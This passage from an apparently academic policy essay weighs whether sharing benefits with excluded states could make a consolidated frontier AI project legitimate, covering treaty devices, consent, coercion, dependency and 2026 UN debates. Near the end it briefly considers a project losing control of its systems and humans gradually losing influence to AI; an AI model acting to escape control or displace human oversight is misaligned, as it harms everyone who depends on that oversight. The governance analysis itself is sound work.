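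The usual reply is that the devices only need to last while power is shifting. Bostrom intends his model of open share ownership for the period before full superintelligence. After that, he thinks governance may have to change fundamentally, and he hopes decision-makers will have superintelligent advisers. The model would have served its purpose if it got everyone to that point with less conflict and more widely spread ownership.

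This reply is convincing about war and racing, because those dangers are greatest during the shift, but less so about benefits, which would mostly be due afterwards. If the devices failed at the end of the shift, excluded states would keep what they had already received and might get little more. They should therefore ask for a large part of the benefits early, in forms that last, such as power stations, trained engineers, computers and copies of models. An enormously rich project might not bother to take these back.

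The table ranks the devices from 1 (most useful to an excluded state) to 9. In a slow shift, the project takes several years to pull ahead and still needs suppliers and customers. In a sudden shift, it gains overwhelming capability within months. The order is a judgement, and a state with a nuclear arsenal or a chip industry might reasonably rank them differently.

| Device | Slow shift | Sudden shift |
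|---|---|---|
| Conditional supply of chips and equipment | 1: the project needs new chips every year | 6: it already has enough chips |
| Bloc of excluded or middle powers | 2: members can protect one another from retaliation | 7: members have little left to withhold |
| Payment in advance or into escrow | 3: pays early, but the sums are limited at first | 1: recipients keep what they have spent; escrow is less safe |
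| Shares granted early | 4: courts and other investors protect owners | 5: depends on leaders who still obey courts |
| Older weights after a fixed delay | 5: a steady supply of useful models | 2: nobody can recall them, but they are soon outdated |
| Small reciprocal steps | 6: limit what either side can lose at once | 8: the project skips the next step |
| Renegotiation dates | 7: useful while outsiders still have leverage | 9: the date comes too late |
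| Data centres abroad and keys to stop them | 8: too drastic for small breaches, and the project has time to get around them | 3: could still stop the project if key-holders acted within hours |
| AI systems trained to keep the treaty | 9: other devices are better proven | 4: could hold if inspectors had finished their work beforehand |

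## Whether shared benefits make the project legitimate

A project could pay excluded states everything it promised and still have no right to tell them what they may build. Philosophers call that right legitimacy. Legitimacy also has practical value, because a government that follows the rules only for the money has no reason to continue once the money stops.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard of legitimacy for international bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They distinguish being legitimate, or having the right to rule, from seeming legitimate, or being believed by most people to have that right. Their concept of ruling includes making rules and attaching penalties or rewards to them. A project that rewarded restraint and punished frontier training would therefore be ruling the excluded states, even without sending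 officials to them.

They deliberately set the standard lower than justice. People disagree too much about justice to wait for a perfectly just institution before cooperating, and the world can't become more just without institutions that work. An unfair division of AI profits therefore wouldn't by itself make a project illegitimate. They also warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution must do something merely because it has the resources. By this reasoning, an AI project wouldn't owe Kenya a share just for being rich. Kenya would have a better claim if the project had forbidden it to compete.

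### Paying outsiders without giving them a vote

Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution's legitimacy by the continuing consent of democratic states, three qualities in how the institution behaves, and the right kind of accountability. Forethought's draft treaty is a good test case because it would pay countries in good standing but might give them no votes.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. Consent from every government isn't necessary, since requiring it would let dictators block a useful institution. Forethought's nine proposed founders are all democracies, but so are Brazil, France and Norway, which would start outside the project. They could sign the guarantee, but that may not amount to voluntary consent. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak democracy hardly joins the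 WTO voluntarily, because staying out would cost it so much. Consent also has to continue, so withdrawing it should have some effect. But a small state that withdrew after the project had reached AGI would lose its own benefits and change nothing else.

The first of the three qualities is minimal moral acceptability. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, which mainly means violating the least disputed human rights, including physical security, freedom from slavery and a basic subsistence. Payments could help people to subsist, but they couldn't excuse violations of the other rights. The risk that the project causes a global catastrophe is a harder problem. The nine founders have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population, so roughly nine in ten of the people exposed would live in countries that had no say in the risks the project took. Buchanan and Keohane don't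 discuss an institution that endangers everyone. A payment might count as compensation for the danger, but only if the recipients had agreed to accept that danger.

The next quality, comparative benefit, means that an institution provides something people couldn't otherwise get. Buchanan and Keohane compare it with alternatives that are feasible, morally acceptable and not too disruptive to switch to. A project can therefore fail this test even if it leaves outsiders better off than an uncontrolled race would, because they might do better still under a project with more members or under joint regulation of several companies. Supporters of a narrow project can answer that those alternatives aren't feasible because Washington would reject them. But that would let the most powerful member make its preferred option the best feasible one simply by refusing the others.

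Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that middle powers could feasibly develop competitive frontier models without the United States by pooling computing power, talent and data. This would be difficult, since by the paper's estimate the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union 5%. Forethought's training limit would rule out such an effort for countries in good standing, so outsiders would lose one alternative against which they could have judged the project.

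A benefit-sharing guarantee can do most for the third quality, integrity, which means that an institution acts in line with its own procedures and goals. But distributing benefits also creates opportunities for corruption and favoritism. Under the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil during the sanctions of the 1990s and early 2000s to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane also cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending rules in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Members of an AI project could similarly overlook a breach by a friendly state when voting on whether it is in good standing.

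Accountability requires that somebody can set standards for an institution, find out whether it has met them, and penalize it if it hasn't. An excluded state would have the treaty's text as a standard, but little information about compliance and almost no way to penalize violations. Accountability to somebody isn't enough. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally answered to its biggest donors, and so has acted in line with their interests. The project would answer to its investors in much the same way.

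Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms on which an institution is held accountable, which requires the institution to be open. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic examine the car. An AI project has a better reason for secrecy than the dealer, because publishing its weights or training methods could help others build the systems the project is supposed to control. It could still publish its accounts, summaries of its safety tests and its reasons for ending a country's good standing. If it persistently refused to release even these, Buchanan and Keohane would presume it illegitimate.

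Money would therefore strengthen the project's case on benefit and integrity but do little for consent or accountability. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution can lack one or two of the three qualities and still be legitimate if the alternative is grim enough and the institution is able and willing to correct the fault. Supporters of consolidation could claim this exception by arguing that the alternative is a race that ends in disaster. But it's hard to be confident that a project would correct its faults when the people harmed by them can't demand it.

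Buchanan and Keohane's whole standard may also be too lenient here, because they wrote it for institutions that don't seek a monopoly on force and that need states' consent for major actions. A project that could disarm other countries would be closer to a government, and they acknowledge that most people now expect a legitimate government to be democratic.

### Whether compensation is enough

#### The case for payment without votes

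Few people argue outright that sharing benefits would be enough to make a project legitimate. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar come closest in *Thoughts on AGI and World Government*. They recommend major benefits and credible assurances for outsiders but are reluctant to give authoritarian countries formal power. They hold these views weakly, and claim only that the chance of a project becoming a world government makes these features more desirable.

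The best argument for this position is that excluded states already have no vote on frontier AI. Kenya doesn't choose the boards of American AI companies, and it wouldn't have a vote in a purely American national project either. If it will have no say, it is better off with a payment than without one. Insisting on a vote could also lead Washington to go ahead alone, and Kenya would then lose the payment.

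MacAskill and Hadshar argue that going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented adds much more moral diversity than going from hundreds of millions to the whole world. The first step multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, and the second by only ten or so. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project.

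Counting people this way misses conflicts of interest. The 760 million people in the founding countries could gain from decisions that harm the other 7.5 billion, and democratic governments answer to their own voters. Buchanan and Keohane consider this disregard for foreigners a basic defect of democracy when it is applied to global institutions. The survey is also weak evidence, because its questions were about people governing their own countries, not about sharing control of AI. And making people better off doesn't establish a right to rule them, just as a company that raises the incomes of everyone in a town doesn't acquire the right to make the town's laws.

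#### The case for a say in decisions

Dennis and colleagues describe "sharing governance" as another form of benefit sharing. They report that the G7 countries had joined all seven major AI governance initiatives that a United Nations body examined, while 118 countries had joined none. They argue that when only a few countries take part, the rules tend not to address other countries' needs.

Excluded states need a say as well as compensation, because nobody can specify all of the compensation in advance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but that promise went unused. If excluded states can't reopen the terms, they depend on members to notice a problem and care about it.

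The main reply is that a project may need to stop a training run within days, and it couldn't do so if 184 more governments had to agree. Many of those governments also don't represent their own people. Equal votes could even be unfair. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) interprets the philosopher Thomas Christiano's democratic theory to mean that decisions made by equal votes are illegitimate if the voters have unequal stakes. That principle doesn't clearly favour the founders, because although they would have invested perhaps a trillion dollars, outsiders would be risking their security and would account for most of the lives at risk.

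Excluded states could have a say without taking part in every decision. They might elect observers with access to safety results, appoint judges to rule on whether a state is in good standing, and hold a veto over changes to the payment formula. None of these powers would slow an emergency shutdown. Washington might still refuse, but refusing such a modest request would make its promise of benefits look less sincere.

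#### The case that the offer is coercive

A country that accepts the bargain may be trying to avoid a penalty more than to gain a benefit. Suppose its trade in AI products is worth 10 a year today, and would rise to 12 if it accepted but fall to 3 under a trade ban if it refused. Accepting would leave it 2 better off than today. But it would also accept a deal worth only 4, which would leave it much poorer than it is now, so its acceptance shows only that it prefers the deal to the ban.

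Dennis and colleagues describe how frontier states could restrict trade in technology that markets would otherwise have spread, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for an agreement that mainly protects their lead. Lefkowitz argues that when states have unequal stakes, negotiated treaties have an advantage over a global vote because each state may decline to join. An AI monopoly would take away much of that freedom, since a state that stayed out would still be affected by what the project did.

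The complaint applies more to the MAGIC plan than to Forethought's draft. The MAGIC plan would penalise countries simply for refusing to sign, whereas under Forethought's draft a country that turned down the money but kept to the conditions would face no ban. Only a state that wanted its own frontier programme could say that the draft forced it to give something up.

Supporters can reply that coercion is sometimes justified. Governments impose sanctions to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and a country has no right to endanger everyone else by training an unsafe AI. That danger is a good reason to penalise unsafe training, but not to cut off ordinary medical software. The project would also have to show that its own training is much safer than the training it forbids. Otherwise it would be claiming a right to take risks that it denies to others.

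*Global Justice in a Globalizing World* takes the argument about coercion further by arguing that global institutions already coerce people, since together they determine people's basic life prospects. Those institutions must therefore ensure that everyone can secure enough food, water, shelter, education and health care. If that is right, the project would owe some benefits to people themselves, whether or not their governments comply. A farmer shouldn't lose access to an AI medical service because her government trained a forbidden model. Splitting the payments into a conditional part and a smaller unconditional one would meet this objection.

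### Dependency and self-determination

Scholars writing about poorer countries often object to the relationship that benefit sharing creates, however large the benefits. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) discusses countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation and racial discrimination. These countries often adopt AI trained mostly on Western data, which can fit local languages, institutions and farming conditions badly. Okolo and Raji call this a form of technological colonialism. Foreign companies also use their lead to dominate local markets, which leaves less room for local companies, and the countries that lead in AI write most of the rules.

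By this account, even a perfectly reliable guarantee could do harm. If a project supplied every school in Nigeria with an excellent tutoring system, fewer Nigerians might learn to build one. The AI strategy that the African Union adopted in 2024 covers risks that foreign frameworks give less attention, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge and data centres' water use. A government that depends on a single foreign supplier would find it harder to act on such priorities.

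In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object to the term itself, because "sharing" can describe a relationship of dependence and "benefits" can hide the fact that companies extracted some of the value from the recipients. They argue that earlier benefit-sharing schemes, including those for genetic resources and outer space, rarely changed the balance of power. They also criticise researchers who ask mainly how benefit sharing could serve American strategy, since that approach could strengthen American dominance without giving poorer countries more autonomy.

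Dennis and colleagues cite a restriction on developing competing AI models as one condition that could undermine a recipient's independence. That restriction is the central condition of the bargain with a consolidated project. They also cite technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which often came with intellectual property terms that made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology.

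These critiques share authors, so their agreement is less telling than it would be if they had reached it separately. Chinasa Okolo also contributed to the report by Dennis and colleagues, and she, Wiaterek and Snoeij all worked on the Oxford framework by Adan and colleagues. The critics also do not reject every restriction, since the Oxford framework defines benefit sharing as fair distribution and access "under conditions of safety".

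They prefer mechanisms that would leave recipients owning something. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), which came out of a workshop linked to the framework, proposes a shared public infrastructure of datasets, open-weight models and APIs, modelled on India's public digital payments system. It also cites N-ATLAS, a multilingual Nigerian language model. It suggests pooling patents, as health organisations have done for medicines, and having the affected countries lead a review of AI's benefits and harms.

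Most of this would be compatible with a limit on frontier training, because a country can build useful language models with far less than 10^27 FLOP. Careful drafting could therefore answer the part of the dependency objection that concerns how the project treats smaller models, but a country would still depend on the project for the most capable systems.

#### What governments asked for at the United Nations

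Governments raised similar concerns in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every government had an equal seat. Organisations and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

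Senegal co-chaired a session on the gaps between countries. Its telecommunications minister, Samba Diouf, called for universal and equitable access to AI and said developing countries should help design and adapt it as well as use it, according to Mwebantu's *Global AI governance* (2026). Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the whole meeting, wanted to begin turning AI into a global public good, with safety built in and people in control. The meeting led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the proposal can't counter American and Chinese dominance but could strengthen other countries' collective position.

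Leaders talked more about danger when the General Assembly opened in September. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Macron and Finland's President Alexander Stubb pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. This account comes from *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, so he had reason to emphasise the calls for restraint.

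None of these requests was for a share of a monopoly's profits. Senegal wanted to help build AI, and a consolidated project would ask it to stay out of the most advanced work. No government in Geneva had a benefit-sharing offer to consider, so Senegal might still accept a good one. But a project that offered mainly cash would mainly be offering something these governments hadn't asked for.

### Living on transfers

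Payments could also weaken the countries that receive them. Today a poor country has some influence because other countries buy its goods, invest in its factories and employ its people. Dennis and colleagues warn that AI that automates labour could erode many poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. If robots in Ohio could sew shirts more cheaply than people in Dhaka, American companies would care less about strikes, floods or elections in Bangladesh.

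The proposed payments look small beside such a loss. If the project distributed $1 trillion a year, Forethought's formula would give Bangladesh, with about 175 million people, roughly $1.4 billion. Its clothing exports earn about $40 billion a year, so losing 4% of those sales would cost it more than the payment. The customers it lost would also have been a source of influence.

The same thing could happen inside the country. People have some power over a government that depends on taxes, because it needs them to work and to cooperate with tax collectors. A government that lives on a foreign payment needs them less. Political scientists have long made this argument about countries that live on oil, although Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, shows that the result isn't inevitable. An AI payment could be worse than oil in one respect, because a state that lives on transfers,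 unlike an oil state, may own nothing its payer needs.

But living on transfers doesn't always make people powerless. Retired people in rich democracies depend heavily on public pensions, and politicians are usually afraid to cut them because pensioners vote. Excluded states would receive transfers but have no vote. This is probably the best reason for thinking outsiders need a say as well as compensation, and it gets stronger as the project relies less on their labour.

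### How the feared danger changes the value of the guarantee

Whether this dependence is acceptable depends on what a government fears most. Some people mainly fear that a project will rush to build superintelligence and lose control of its systems within months. The guarantee is useful against that danger because, if it kept frightened outsiders from theft, racing or an attack, the project would have time to pause and test its systems.

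If the guarantee is meant to give the project time to pause, it has to work for only a few years, and mainly on rivals. China's reaction could decide whether the project had that time, while payments to Senegal or Bangladesh would add almost none, however fair they were. Excluded states' lack of a vote would also matter less, because a government might reasonably accept a temporary arrangement it considered unfair if the alternative was a much higher chance that everyone would die.

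Others expect people to lose influence slowly, as AI systems take over work, administration and defence until nobody in power needs the public any more. This could happen without any single accident, even if the AI always followed its instructions. A guarantee does much less against this danger and could make it worse. Consolidation would concentrate control of AI, and regular payments would make it easier for governments to accept the loss of their industries and expertise. By the time they noticed how little influence they had left, they might have no way to recover it. Although *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is mainly concerned with catastrophe, it asks what recourse anyone would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke its agreements. It also warns that centralised control of computing power poses a major risk of authoritarian rule.

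Two governments could therefore agree about every probability and still reach opposite conclusions about the same offer. As an invented example, suppose each sees a 10% chance of sudden catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 100, and a 30% chance of a slow loss of influence. The guarantee would lower the first chance to 8% and raise the second to 35%. The lower chance of catastrophe reduces each government's expected loss by 2. A government that counts the loss of influence as 20 should accept, because the higher chance of losing influence adds only 1 to its expected loss. A government that counts it as 60 should refuse, because the higher chance adds 3.

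Excluded states would want different terms depending on which risk worried them. A government worried about sudden catastrophe should prefer cash, finished products and strict inspections, which give nobody the means to race. One worried about a slow loss of influence should prefer trained engineers, local computing power, models it can alter and a say in decisions, even if the payments were smaller. But the project could hardly give China benefits that would help it build a rival, so China, whose restraint would matter most, would probably receive the terms that did least to protect its independence.
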